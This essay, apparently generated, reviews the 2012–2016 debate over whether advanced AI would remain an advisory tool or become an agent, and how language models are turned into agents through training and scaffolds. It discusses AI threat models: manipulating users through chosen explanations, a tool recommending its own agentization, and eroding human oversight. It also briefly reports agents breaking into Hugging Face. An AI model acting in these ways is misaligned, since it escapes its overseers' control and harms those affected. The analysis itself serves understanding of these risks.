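# Tool AIs becoming agents: the 2012 and 2016 forecasts and the record of language models

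## What separates a tool from an agent

In writing on AI safety, a tool AI is a system that produces and displays options or answers and leaves every action to a person. An agent AI chooses actions and carries them out itself, usually over many steps. Given the request "book me the cheapest sensible flight", a tool shows a ranked list that might include a 6 a.m. departure with two changes for $80 and a direct flight at ten for $120. The user then decides which flight is sensible and whether to buy it. An agent decides for itself whether saving $40 justifies two changes, then books the ticket on the airline's site, entering the passenger's name and charging the card.

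Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, brought the distinction into the debate about advanced AI in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012). He proposed that general AI, meaning AI with abilities across all fields, would by default work like Google Maps. The essayist Gwern Branwen answered in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that tools would lose to agents, which would be more profitable and more intelligent.

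Tool AI is sometimes confused with oracle AI. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) defines an oracle as an AI that does not act in the world except by answering questions. That definition alone would also cover a tool that lists flights. But the oracle in these discussions usually has goals of its own, and its builders restrict it to answering questions because they do not trust those goals. Karnofsky's tool has no goals of its own. The two could look identical on screen but rank flights for different reasons. The tool puts the direct flight first because it scored best on price and travel time. An oracle whose goal was to make correct predictions might put first the flight whose arrival time is easiest to predict.

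### Execution, unattended steps and outcomes

The booked ticket differs from the list in three ways. Software made the purchase, it took many steps without a person, and it pursued an outcome instead of producing an answer and stopping. Products combine these properties in almost any way. When a customer presses "buy" on a travel site, software charges the card, but it takes only that one step, and a person chose the flight. A research program might run unattended for twenty minutes, read the fare rules on forty sites, and still end with a list. An oracle, if anyone built one, would pursue an outcome but do nothing except answer.

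Pursuit of an outcome is the hardest of these to see from outside, and it shows mostly when something goes wrong. If the card payment fails, a script with fixed steps stops and displays an error, while a system that pursues the booking tries again, looks for another seller, or moves to the next flight on its list. None of this requires desire or awareness. Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, define goal-directedness as the degree to which a system acts *as if* its designers had built or trained it to achieve a particular quantifiable objective. They also list directness of impact (how far the system affects the world without a human in between), long-term planning, and underspecification (the degree to which a system can reach a goal without instructions on how to reach it). The word "sensible" in the flight request is a small example of underspecification,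 since an agent has to work out which flights qualify, a decision that a tool leaves to the user.

All three properties above come in degrees, and so does agency. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, grade systems by the complexity of their goals and suggest the length of the plan needed as a rough measure of that complexity. *AI Agents That Matter* (2024) notes that the traditional definition of an agent in AI, an entity that perceives its environment and acts upon it, includes thermostats. A thermostat also has all three properties to a fair degree, since it switches the boiler itself, runs all winter without supervision and holds a set temperature.

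A thermostat can be called an agent but is harmless, so the label alone does not imply danger. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes agency as resting on affordances (the range of actions open to a system), goal-directedness and intelligence, and argues that humans risk losing control of a system only if it has all three. A thermostat has few affordances and little intelligence, since it controls one switch and has almost no knowledge.

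Counting agents requires a cutoff. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of 30 deployed products, includes a system only if it can reliably make at least three tool calls on its own. A tool call is a request to run an outside program, such as a search engine or a payment form. The system must also choose its own tools and have write access to a computer, so that it can change things as well as read them. The threshold of three is arbitrary, but an outsider can check whether a system meets it, which is not true of most definitions of agency. The index also grades autonomy by what remains for the user to do, on a five-level scale from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer.

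### Three borderline products

Karnofsky's model tool is a navigation app, which clearly leaves execution to the driver. Yet many drivers follow each instruction without thinking, and Branwen describes them as "appendages" of the app. Their obedience changes the traffic that the app measures. If the app picks the best route for each driver separately, it can make driving in an area worse for everyone. This resembles Braess's paradox, in which a new road slows a whole network because each driver makes the individually best choice. In *Tools versus agents*, the mathematician and philosopher Stuart Armstrong (2012) raised a similar worry about far stronger systems. The best plan from a superintelligent tool would probably read as a series of obscure instructions (fund this laboratory, email that politician), and the person carrying them out would depend on the tool's own summary to know their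 purpose.

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues that, on any reasonable definition, whether something has agency depends on the frame of reference. A navigation app considered alone calculates routes, but a system made up of the app and a million drivers who follow its directions steers traffic. The app is still a tool, because a driver who knows a better road can take it and the app can only recalculate. The safety of this arrangement, however, comes from drivers' willingness to overrule the app, which can fade even if the software doesn't change.

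A chatbot that runs a web search is a tool, but only with a small exemption from the strict definition. It sends a query to a server, which is an action, and it usually does so without asking. Karnofsky anticipated this case and allowed a tool a fixed, safe set of simple actions for collecting data, with Google's programming interface as his example. Staufer and colleagues similarly separate web search in chatbots from browser agents, because the search mainly retrieves and summarises information. Reading data also carries different risks from writing it, since a search that goes wrong normally gives the user a bad answer, while a purchase that goes wrong loses them money.

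A chat product can easily stop qualifying for the exemption, though. Staufer and colleagues place regular chat at the lowest of their five levels and "deep research" modes, sometimes within the same product, at levels three to five. ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates websites from inside a chat window, covers much of the scale. Staufer and colleagues warn that its users may not anticipate which request will have consequences outside the conversation.

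The coding assistant that asks before every command is the hardest of the three to classify. It pursues an outcome, such as a program that passes its tests, and works out the steps itself. Before it edits a file or runs a command, it shows a permission prompt and waits for a person to approve that action, which keeps a human in the loop. Judged by how many steps it takes unattended, it looks like a tool, but it is an agent on the other two criteria. "Agent with a human in the loop" describes it better than "tool" does, because the person can veto actions but does not carry out the work. The five-level scale supports this description, since it places a user who only approves actions one level below full autonomy. Removing the prompt would make the assistant an unattended agent with no other change to the software.

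Designers can also require approval at some steps and not others. When a user asks for a flight, ChatGPT Agent browses without asking for approval until checkout, while Comet, Perplexity's AI browser, runs to the end once it has started.

### How a language model comes to act

The systems at issue since 2022 are language models, which by themselves output only text. With four additions, a language model can also take actions, such as buying a ticket.

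The first stage is pretraining, in which developers train a neural network, a large web of adjustable numerical connections, to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection. Given "the flight from Oslo to Rome leaves at", the model assigns a probability to every possible continuation. Training then adjusts the connections, or weights, to make the word that actually came next more probable. The usual penalty for a prediction is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the actual next word. The penalty is about 0.7 when *p* is 0.5 and about 4.6 when *p* is 0.01. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reports that pretraining uses billions or trillions of examples, weeks or months of computation, and tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

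The resulting base model contains a lot of information about flights but is a poor travel assistant. It may continue "book me the cheapest sensible flight" with a second request, because such sentences often appeared in lists in its training text. The training penalty depends only on how accurately the model predicts text and doesn't favour one state of the world over another, so Bengio and colleagues hold that a model at this stage is not goal-directed.

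Next, developers train the model to follow instructions. They show it many requests paired with good responses, and it learns to produce the same kind of response to new requests. After this training, the model can produce the list of flights.

Reinforcement learning adds training by trial and reward. The model makes an attempt, the attempt is scored, and training makes behaviour that scored well more likely. In the version used for the first chatbots, the score reflects human preferences between answers. A newer version uses rewards that a computer can verify, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct or a program works. The same method extends to actions. For example, a model could practise on a copy of an airline's website and receive a reward of 1 when an attempt ends with the right ticket and 0 otherwise. Over thousands of attempts, the sequences of clicks that end in a ticket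 become more common without anyone having to demonstrate them, including sequences that no human would have thought of. Imitation teaches a model what people typically write next, while this kind of reward pushes it towards whatever gets the result. Much of the outcome-seeking in current agents comes from this training.

The last component, the scaffold, is ordinary software around the model that gives it a goal, runs the actions it outputs and returns the results to it. InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026) describes the core of OpenAI's coding agent, and of AI agents generally, as a loop that takes the user's input and uses a language model to generate either tool calls or a response.

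To book the flight, the scaffold might first assemble a text that contains the request and a description of the available programs, say one that searches for flights and one that pays. The model outputs a line that names the search program, with Oslo, Rome and a date filled in. The scaffold recognises the format of the line, runs the search, appends the results to the text and passes it back to the model. The model's next output may name the payment program, which the scaffold also runs. The loop continues until the model outputs an ordinary reply, such as a confirmation for the user. On long jobs, the scaffold also has to manage which text the model receives, because a model can process only a limited amount at once.

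When the model names the payment program, no payment has been made yet. The scaffold can execute the payment, which makes the model an agent; show the user a permission prompt, which makes it an agent with a human in the loop; or print the line as advice, which makes it a tool. The model's weights are the same in all three cases. Who executes and how many steps run unattended are therefore largely choices in the scaffold, and they are easy to change. It is harder to say where the pursuit of an outcome comes from. Training supplies part of it, but Bengio and colleagues note that even a base model can serve a goal if the scaffold writes the goal into the text, since the model then outputs what a person with that goal would plausibly have written. They concede that their own proposal for a deliberately non-agentic system has the same weakness, because a user could repeatedly ask it what an agent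 would do next and have a scaffold carry out the answers. Converting a system that answers into one that acts is called agentization, and it can take very little code.

### From 2012 to 2026

Karnofsky made the case for tools in 2012, and Branwen made the case against them in 2016. Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) questioned the habit of picturing advanced AI as a single rational agent. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Auto-GPT, an early scaffold that ran a language model in a loop towards a goal, appeared in March 2023. Of the 30 products in the index by Staufer and colleagues, 24 came out or gained major agentic features in 2024 and 2025. OpenAI first launched Codex CLI, a coding agent that runs on the user's own machine, in April 2025, according to Bolin's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (2026). In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform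 for sharing AI models.

This history raises two questions. The first is whether agents displaced tools sooner or later than the arguments of 2012 and 2016 implied. The second is whether agents are dangerous in the ways those arguments predicted. People in the debate cared about the difference between tools and agents because they expected agents, unlike tools, to deceive their users, gather resources and resist interruption. By late 2026, enough agents were in use to check whether they do.

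## The 2012 proposal: general AI that works like Google Maps

Karnofsky made his proposal while explaining why GiveWell would not recommend the Singularity Institute (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), a charity concerned with the risks of advanced AI. As Karnofsky understood the institute's position, people might build general AI within 20 to 100 years, and it would have a utility function, a rule that scores every possible state of the world. The AI would act to raise the score, and nobody would be strong enough to stop it. The institute therefore wanted to work out in advance how to write a "Friendly" utility function, one reasonably in harmony with what humans want.

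Karnofsky expected this to fail. He put the chance of a catastrophic outcome above 90%, even if 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the design, because complex plans usually go wrong without trials and corrections. He also complained that the institute assumed a general AI would act on a utility function, although the software he knew did not work that way.

Karnofsky's main example was Google Maps. The program scores several routes on factors such as distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one. A user who dislikes the route can change the settings and ask again. Whether the user takes the route does not affect the scores, so misleading the user would not raise them. Karnofsky thought nearly all software could work this way. IBM's question-answering system Watson ran as an agent when it played the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but it could just as well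 display its top candidate answers with a score beside each.

### One calculation with two endings

Karnofsky described tools and agents as two-step programs that share their first step. Using an existing data set *D*, the program calculates which action *A* would maximise some parameter *P*. For a flight search, *P* might combine price and travel time. An agent then executes *A*. A tool instead summarises the calculation for its user, including what *A* is, what would probably happen along the way, and which other actions would also score well. In symbols, both programs compute

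*A*\* = the action *A* that maximises *P*(*A*, *D*)

and they differ only in whether the next line is execute(*A*\*) or report(*A*\*). The tool works out what would maximise *P*, but no step in it tries to make *P* large. For this reason Karnofsky called it a category error to describe such a program as wanting something.

He had tried out the idea a year earlier on Jaan Tallinn, one of Skype's founding engineers, in a phone call and about six weeks of emails, published as *Phone conversation, 5/10/11* (2011). Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, also took part in the call. In one email Karnofsky wrote pseudocode, an informal sketch of a program, for what he called the Google Maps AGI. It has four steps:

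1. Turn the user's request into a utility function that scores outcomes.
2. For each possible action, predict the outcome from a fixed set of data.
3. Score the predicted outcome, and remember the action if it beats the best so far.
4. Report the winning action, with predictions of its consequences at different times and under different assumptions.

The sketch contains a utility function, although Karnofsky's essay says that a tool isn't driven by one. The program builds the function from a single request and uses it only to rank the options, much as a travel site sorts flights by price.

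Karnofsky told Tallinn that only the prediction step would have to go beyond what people and computers could already do. He imagined that researchers would work out how humans turn data into predictions and run the same procedure on better hardware. Computers had overtaken people at arithmetic in this way, without rewriting their own code. He doubted that trial and error could produce general intelligence. The method works for chess because a computer can simulate the game exactly, but a general AI would seem to need a perfect simulation of the real world to practise in.

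### Possible, expected and safer

The proposal combines three claims: that tool AI is possible, that people should expect general AI to take this form by default, and that it would be safer than an agent. Each could be true without the others, and they rest on different evidence.

The claim that such an AI is possible depends on how intelligence works inside a program. Karnofsky thought, though not with high confidence, that intelligence involves considering possible actions and scoring them before taking any of them. If programmers can find where in the code scoring ends and execution begins, they can leave out the execution, though less cleanly if the system's abilities don't come in separate parts.

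He based his view that general AI would be a tool by default on the history of software. Almost every program until then could run as a tool, most did, and such programs kept becoming better than humans in new fields. In the emails to Tallinn, he also predicted that developers would not connect software to something that acts unless they were very confident that this was safe. He concluded that anyone who expected general AI to be different had to explain why.

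A tool could misunderstand a question and rank a terrible option first, but Karnofsky argued that it would have no motive to disguise the mistake, so a user who examined its reasoning could catch it. He agreed with Tallinn that a powerful tool would be enormously dangerous, because it would help its user get whatever the user wanted. He worried more about a person using it to take control of the world than about the software itself, and thought it would be safe with a well-meaning user who let other people impose checks.

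### Self-improvement, data and a race for power

Karnofsky disagreed with two claims he had often heard: that general AI would come from a program rewriting its own code, and that such a program would inevitably be an agent. He argued that developers could put a tool through a set number of rounds of improvement, or stop when it reached a chosen level of intelligence, and the result would be a better tool. He also expected the ability to self-improve to arrive with general AI or after it, so a program that could improve itself would already be valuable as an adviser.

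Another objection was that a tool might need more data to score its options, and gathering data is an action. Karnofsky's proposed tool would work with the data it had. If more data would help, the tool would report what to collect and why, and a person would decide whether to collect it. Developers could later remove human review from specific steps, once experiments in that field had shown that those steps worked as intended.

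This last concession matters for judging his forecast, because he described tool mode as a way to progress by experiment towards a safe agent, not as a permanent limit on AI. Developers would be following his plan if they tested a system as a tool before letting it act, but not if they removed the human review first and learned about the failures afterwards.

The third objection was that people would build agents anyway to gain power before their rivals. Karnofsky replied that programmers this reckless would be ignoring the conventional wisdom about testing software before it acts, and would be unlikely to slow down to apply a theory of Friendliness. He thought the right response would be security measures to stop them. This is a fair answer to the Singularity Institute because it gives a reason to doubt that the institute's research would help in a race. But Karnofsky did not deny that a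 race would produce agents, and he did not address developers seeking only profit, the case Branwen later focused on.

Tallinn had pressed Karnofsky on how easily a tool could be turned into an agent. A short "master" program could query the tool and carry out its answers in a loop. In Tallinn's example, the program repeatedly queries the tool for which data to send over the internet to minimise the oxygen in the atmosphere. Karnofsky accepted that such a program was probably trivial to write. Modern scaffolds work the same way, with more ordinary goals. Tallinn also predicted that groups with competing systems would want to reduce the time each system spent waiting for a human. Karnofsky agreed, but thought this mattered little, because the first reckless owner of a powerful tool would probably win without turning it into an agent.

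By the end, Tallinn thought there was probably less than a 1% chance that the first general AI would be a tool, have no harmful side effects and not be used to create another kind of AI. He suggested that Karnofsky's figure was above 99%, and Karnofsky said this might be close enough for their purposes.

### What the pseudocode leaves unexplained

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, responded in June 2012 with *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*. He called four components of the pseudocode "magical", meaning only that nobody had yet said how they would work. The program has to understand what the user wants, model the world well enough to predict consequences, find a good plan without trying every possibility, and explain the plan to the user.

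The phrase "each possible action" in the pseudocode obscures how hard it is to find a plan. A plan with 20 steps and ten choices at each step has 10²⁰ versions, and a computer that checked a billion of them per second would need more than 3,000 years, so real planning programs use shortcuts. Yudkowsky used Rubik's Cube to show how much work good shortcuts require. Counting the moves in a given solution is easy, but it took 15 years to prove that some position needs at least 20 moves, and another 15 to produce a program that solves every position in at most 20. A planner for real-world problems would therefore return a good plan rather than the best one, and its choice would depend on its shortcuts as well as on the user's wishes. To outdo humanity at such problems, it might have to do original research and write new programs.

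These points show that the pseudocode is not yet a design, and that nobody can judge its safety until someone fills in the missing parts. They do not show that a tool is worse than an agent, because an agent also needs to understand its task, model the world and search for plans. Yudkowsky concluded that the two would look much more alike inside than outside, so building either safely would require nearly the same specialists. He allowed that tool AI might be the right approach.

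A tool needs to explain its plans more than an agent does. When the chess computer Deep Blue recommended a pawn move, the full explanation was a tree of billions of possible continuations. A more advanced system might recommend a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, and no human could check unaided that the protein would fold as predicted. The user would have to trust the answer or ask for plans that people can understand.

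### The disease example

Requiring an understandable plan raises the question of how the program selects its explanation. Yudkowsky illustrated this with an example from a commenter on the discussion site LessWrong, in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program answers that the patient will inevitably die soon and that this prediction is 99.999% reliable. The patient despairs and commits suicide, which gets rid of the disease at no cost and makes the prediction true.

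Here the program has favoured an explanation that proves accurate, even though the explanation itself caused the death. If the program were rewarded for good outcomes instead of accuracy, it might instead give the patient false information because believing it would lead to a better result. In both cases, a program that only displays text causes harm through its effect on the reader.

The example depends on whether the program scores what would happen if someone carried out a plan or what would happen if it displayed a particular message. Only the second would lead it to choose words for their effect on the reader. Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 16: Tool AIs* (2014), notes for an online reading group, recommends the first. Suppose the user wants paperclips. A program that scores plans by how many paperclips they would produce if carried out will rank an unattractive plan above a persuasive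 but less productive one, even if the user is sure to reject the unattractive plan. A participant in the LessWrong thread *What exactly is the difference between a “tool” and an “agent”* made a similar point, that a tool would tend to choose its answer separately from how it presents it, but admitted that each such detail made it less certain that future AI would be built this way.

Karnofsky suggested a concrete version in the comments under Yudkowsky's reply. He imagined that someone had found an efficient approximation of AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent. The program would compute AIXI's policy, its rule for what to do in each situation, but contain no code for carrying it out. A fixed procedure with no goal of its own would print the policy in readable form and answer questions about its effects. People would adjust the program until the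 policy looked safe, then put it into practice by other means. After enough successes, they could automate more of the process.

Yudkowsky replied that AIXI could not supply a readable policy. It predicts only its own stream of inputs, by combining a huge number of possible programs, and nobody knows which parts of those programs stand for atoms, people or anything else. Even with a better model, the printing procedure would have to select which consequences to mention. He imagined two plans for rescuing his grandmother from a burning house, one of which destroys her music collection. A summary of every physical effect would never end, while a shorter one could leave out the music unless the program took into account that she cared about it.

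This is a stronger objection to Karnofsky's safety claim than the disease example, because a tool with no reason to deceive people can still mislead them by omission. Karnofsky answered that ordinary software had solved this kind of problem many times. He said Google Maps doesn't reason as he does, but its map lets him understand and use its predictions. Yudkowsky countered with the winning entry in the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict which films people would like. It blended 107 algorithms, and he thought it would be hard to say why it recommended anything. Karnofsky guessed that its developers had good interfaces for finding out. Neither settled the matter, which depended on how people would eventually build general AI.

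### Software that acts without asking

Yudkowsky's best evidence against tools as the default came from existing technology. Computers reallocate memory without asking permission, and cars adjust their fuel mix and stability control automatically. Factory robots move without displaying suggestions to a worker, and trading programs place orders within microseconds. Yudkowsky argued that programs that advise people are easy to notice because people deal with them directly, but that most code doesn't advise anyone, since human advice usually costs too much or adds too little. He also observed that AI programmers were more interested in building self-driving cars than in improving Google Maps.

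These examples refute the idea that software normally gives advice and waits for a person to act, but they are weaker evidence against Karnofsky's prediction that developers hand over control only when they are confident of the result. Fuel injection and factory robots do narrow jobs that engineers can test thoroughly, so automating them fits his step-by-step approach. The examples don't show whether developers would be equally patient with a general system, whose possible actions they could not test in advance.

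### Plans that make the tool an agent

Armstrong's 2012 essay *Tools versus agents* had already raised the problem of depending on a tool's own summaries. It also argued that if the program considers how people will react, it will favour plans that nobody will want to stop halfway, since an abandoned plan achieves nothing. He concluded that a tool would be only slightly safer than an agent. This argument again assumes that the program predicts the effect of its own advice.

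His later post, *Tools want to become agents* (2014), does not need that assumption. Suppose a user asks for the best plan to achieve some goal with the resources available. One of those resources is the AI itself, which may be faster and more capable than anyone on the staff. For almost any goal, the best plan may then be to turn the AI into an agent with that goal. For example, if a warehouse manager asks how to avoid running out of stock, letting the AI place the orders could work better than having it send a busy manager a list every morning. The AI can recommend this simply because the plan scores well, without wanting anything. Armstrong noted that the plan might not say openly that it would turn the AI into an agent. The change could be a side effect, or the plan could copy the software into another system or arrange for people to keep consulting the AI and following its advice.

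One commenter replied that a tool told to do a finite job and stop would not create an agent that keeps going. Armstrong answered that a program can suggest a plan and then stop, even if the plan is to make it an agent. He accepted that he had shown this only for a toy case, and that how far it applied to real systems was a much larger question. A tool can therefore sincerely advise its user to turn it into an agent. If the advice is plainly worded, the user can still refuse, so the AI remains a tool only as long as people prefer that to a more efficient agent.

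### Danger within the search

The philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed tools in *Superintelligence* (2014), alongside oracles, genies and sovereigns. A genie carries out one command and waits for the next, while a sovereign pursues broad, long-range objectives without waiting. He suggested that a genie could show its user the likely results of a command and ask for confirmation before starting, much as coding agents now do with permission prompts. According to *Superintelligence 15*, from the same reading group, his oracles could include tools without goals.

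Bostrom considered the suggestion that people build ordinary software that "simply does what it is programmed to do". All software does this in the trivial sense that it follows its code. If the phrase means that the software behaves as its programmers intended, ordinary programs often don't, and a failure in a superintelligent program could be far worse.

Bostrom's main argument was that a tool would need powerful internal processes to search through many possible answers to hard questions. He warned that these processes could discover dangerous solutions or develop agent-like behaviour that nobody had planned. For example, a program asked for the fastest way to end an epidemic might find a plan that meets this criterion through a measure its users would abhor. This could happen without anyone giving the program a harmful goal, because the criterion may omit something that matters. If people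 carry out the plan without understanding it, the program's lack of an execute step will not protect them.

He also saw an advantage in building an agent openly. *Superintelligence* argues that a well-designed agent, which keeps its values separate from its beliefs, has a known place where people can inspect the criteria it will use to choose its actions. A system that became agent-like by accident would have no such place. This reverses Karnofsky's view that tools are the more transparent design, but it applies only if engineers can build agents whose values are clearly separate from their beliefs.

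Grace questioned the assumption that every powerful tool searches for plans. A person could instead describe what they intend to do and ask the program for the main consequences. Such a program would select its output for how accurately it describes those consequences, not for its effect on the world, and it might compute the output directly from the input without comparing many candidates. Bostrom's argument is therefore strongest against a tool that invents plans, like the one in Karnofsky's pseudocode, and weaker against one that evaluates people's plans. With later language models, people could ask the same chat program to invent a plan or evaluate one.

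### Karnofsky's change of view

In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (September 2016), Karnofsky wrote that he had once thought the difference between tools and agents was a likely reason experts were unconcerned about advanced AI. He no longer believed they had a strong reason to be unconcerned. His longer account, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* (2016), says that he had watched how researchers received Bostrom's book and had not seen any of them use an argument like his, which made him doubt that the distinction was important at all.

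He also gave two technical reasons. He now thought reinforcement learning might make an effective agent much easier and faster to build than an effective tool. Reinforcement learning and deep learning, which trains large neural networks, also seemed to make it extremely hard to see how a program reaches its results. In 2012 he had recognised both possibilities but thought them unlikely.

The revision weakens all three of Karnofsky's original claims to different degrees. If agents are easier to build, there is less reason to expect tools by default. If developers train a system instead of writing its reasoning line by line, they may have no separate scoring step to connect to a display, and users lose much of the transparency that was supposed to let them catch mistakes. In the longer account, he wrote that the tool approach still had some potential, but that he now saw a greater risk that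 it would be infeasible.

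## The 2016 argument that tools would give way to agents

Karnofsky published his doubts about tool AI in September 2016. Branwen linked to an article about killer robots in his newsletter for the previous month, *August 2016 News* (2016), and commented that tool AIs want to become agent AIs, which is also the thesis of his *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. "Want" is a figure of speech for competitive pressure. Branwen argues that users and their competitors turn tools into agents, whatever the software recommends. Armstrong's similarly titled 2014 post, *Tools want to become agents*, instead described a tool whose best plan is to turn itself into an agent.

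Branwen gives two arguments. The economic one, which others had made before, is that agents are worth more than tools because they replace the people who would otherwise carry out or approve each step. The other is that a system free to choose its own data, computation and experiments also learns and reasons better, so an agent would beat a tool even at answering questions. If both are right, a world in which everyone uses tools is unstable, because anyone who switches to an agent first gets both advantages.

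### Which parts date from 2016

Branwen's index, the *‘tech economics’ directory*, dates the essay to 2016, but Branwen has kept revising it, and readers have to work out the age of many passages from their contents. Later additions include the remarks on GPT-3 (a language model released in 2020), a footnote about the people who rated answers for GPT-3 and GPT-4, and the accounts of YouTube's recommendations and Pentagon policy in 2019. Many of the studies in the essay's long lists also appeared in 2017 or later.

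The economic argument predates the notes on language models. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes it as a worry that the incentives to give tools more general abilities will be too strong, especially if several organisations compete. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith quotes the argument's central passage in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) and dates it 2018. More has been added to the argument about intelligence, but its main examples, such as the Go program AlphaGo, were available in 2016.

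### Outcomes instead of advice

Branwen's economic argument starts from what people want to buy. Someone searching a photo collection wants one particular picture and doesn't care about a program's error rate on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition. An investor wants profits more than a stock tip that stays good for a few microseconds. A traveller using Google Maps wants to reach the destination without driving. In each case, people accept advice as a substitute because they can't yet buy the outcome itself.

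The stock tip is the strongest of these examples, since it expires before anyone can read it. Other requests fit the premise less well. A person who asks for an explanation of Braess's paradox wants only the explanation, so an agent has nothing further to do. Carlsmith lists translating, classifying proteins and predicting people's responses as tasks that don't seem to need an AI that plans, at least at the level of performance he saw. People may also prefer to make some decisions themselves, such as which flight is sensible. So the premise applies mainly to tasks in which the answer is a step towards something else, though much paid work is like that.

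*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) repeats the photo and stock examples but changes the argument. It describes a tool as a program that follows an instruction such as "send this email", and an agent as one that receives a goal such as "increase customer satisfaction". Software that sends an email has already acted, so it would not be a tool in Karnofsky's strict sense. Branwen and the 2025 version both predict that people will give AI broader goals, but only Branwen predicts that they will also stop carrying out the steps themselves.

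Software can be made to pursue an outcome without taking the final decision away from a person, as happened at YouTube. According to a footnote that Branwen added later, the company replaced a system that predicted the next video a user would watch with one that used REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning method. The work's lead author said in a 2019 talk that the new system took account of how recommendations affect what users do afterwards, which the predictive models had ignored, and that it produced YouTube's largest improvement from a single launch in two years. Users still saw suggestions and chose what to click.

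### The person as a bottleneck

Branwen's next premise is that people are slow. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, gives the cost. If a fraction *p* of a job's time goes to a part that becomes *s* times faster, the whole job speeds up by

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

The term 1 − *p* is the share of time that doesn't improve, such as human review. If review takes half the time, making the software ten times faster speeds up the job by a factor of 1/(0.5 + 0.05), or about 1.8. The speedup stays below 2 however large *s* becomes. If review takes a tenth of the time, the same tenfold improvement gives a speedup of about 5.3, and the limit is 10.

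Branwen applies the first case to high-frequency trading, in which programs buy and sell within fractions of a second. If a person overseeing such a program accounts for half the delay in its decisions, speeding up everything else can never make it more than twice as fast, a crippling disadvantage against competitors that have no such person. Branwen connects this to Knight Capital, a trading firm whose faulty software caused enormous losses in 2012. No firm in that business could keep many people in the loop and stay profitable, so when something went wrong, it was hard for anyone to find the problem and step in before the money was lost.

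By the same law, the pressure to remove people should grow as AI improves. In a one-hour job, for example, software might take 54 minutes and a reviewer six.

| Speed of the software | Software time | Review time | Total | Further speed-up from dropping review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 54 min | 6 min | 60 min | 1.1 times |
| 10 times faster | 5.4 min | 6 min | 11.4 min | 2.1 times |
| 100 times faster | 0.54 min | 6 min | 6.54 min | 12 times |

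The reviewer works at the same pace throughout, but accounts for little of the total time at first and more than nine tenths of it at the end. Branwen argues that at that point it may be worth replacing the reviewer with an AI that is inferior in many respects, as long as it is much faster or cheaper.

Amdahl's law assumes a fixed job whose parts follow one another. Outside trading, work often doesn't have to be arranged that way. The software can start its next task while a person checks the last one, several people can review at once, or one person can check a sample. Review then costs wages but no longer limits the speed of the whole operation. The importance of delay also depends on the purchase. A traveller loses little by taking two minutes to check a flight before paying for it, but two minutes is far too long in high-frequency trading. The premise is therefore strongest where a competitor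 can profit from any delay, or where a job has so many small steps that waiting for approval takes up most of the day.

### When checking makes results worse

Branwen argues that a slow human reviewer who catches mistakes becomes less useful as the software improves, and can eventually make the results worse. The main example is advanced chess, in which a person and a program play as a team. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to check for blunders. By the late 1990s and early 2000s, the players, who were often not grandmasters, left most of the play to the program and picked among the moves it suggested. Their choices still helped a great deal. From around 2007, teams increasingly won because a person on the other side made a mistake, sometimes by clicking on the wrong square. People now contribute mostly before the game, by preparing openings.

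A little arithmetic shows how a competent checker can become harmful. Suppose a program makes 1,000 decisions and gets 100 wrong. A person reviews them all, catches half of the errors and wrongly overrules 1% of the correct decisions. The review removes 50 errors and adds nine, which is a good trade. If a better program gets only ten wrong, the same person removes five errors and adds about ten. In general, where the program's error rate is *e*, the person catches a share *c* of its errors and spoils a share *o* of its correct decisions, review reduces the number of errors only if

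*c* × *e* > *o* × (1 − *e*)

As *e* falls, the left side shrinks towards zero but the right side doesn't. But the formula treats all errors as equal. If one of the five errors that the person catches would have done as much harm as a hundred ordinary ones, the review is still worthwhile. In chess the worst possible mistake loses one game, so the example is weak evidence about jobs in which a rare mistake can ruin a company or kill someone.

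Branwen also cites aviation, where human error causes the overwhelming majority of airline accidents and it is unclear whether a human pilot makes a flight safer overall. This evidence is weaker because if the autopilot flies the routine hours and the pilot takes over when something unusual happens, more accidents will occur under the pilot's control even if the pilot handles unusual situations better than the autopilot would. Accident statistics also leave out the flights that a pilot saved.

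People who keep the formal right to refuse a machine's recommendations may stop using it. Branwen describes drivers who lose the skill to question their directions, and a US Air Force that could not hire and retain enough pilots to oversee its drones, with signs that the overworked pilots who remained were starting to approve decisions automatically. A later note adds that by 2019 Pentagon papers had begun to discuss autonomous weapons that people could only audit afterwards. Another note, on training GPT-3 and GPT-4 with human ratings, reports that raters are easily fooled by text that is fluent but wrong, or that covers things they don't know. Better working conditions might make a bored reviewer pay attention, but they won't help a reviewer who can't judge the quality of an answer.

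### Competition and the escape clause

The argument does not require everyone to prefer agents. Branwen expects people who do without agents to lose out in economic and military competition, and notes that preferences differ, so some people will choose agents whatever the rest decide. The second prediction would hold even if only a few people adopted agents and almost everyone else kept using tools. Only the first implies that agents displace tools, and it requires agents to give their users enough of an advantage to take business or territory from others.

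The conclusion comes with an escape clause. People will systematically prefer agents to tools "unless they’re considerably worse", a condition that any early agent might fail to meet. Branwen also names several brakes that may "slow or stop" adoption:

- unusual situations that suit a tool better
- legal regulation
- fear of rare but very bad outcomes
- worry about failures that strike many systems at once, such as someone hacking a whole fleet of drones

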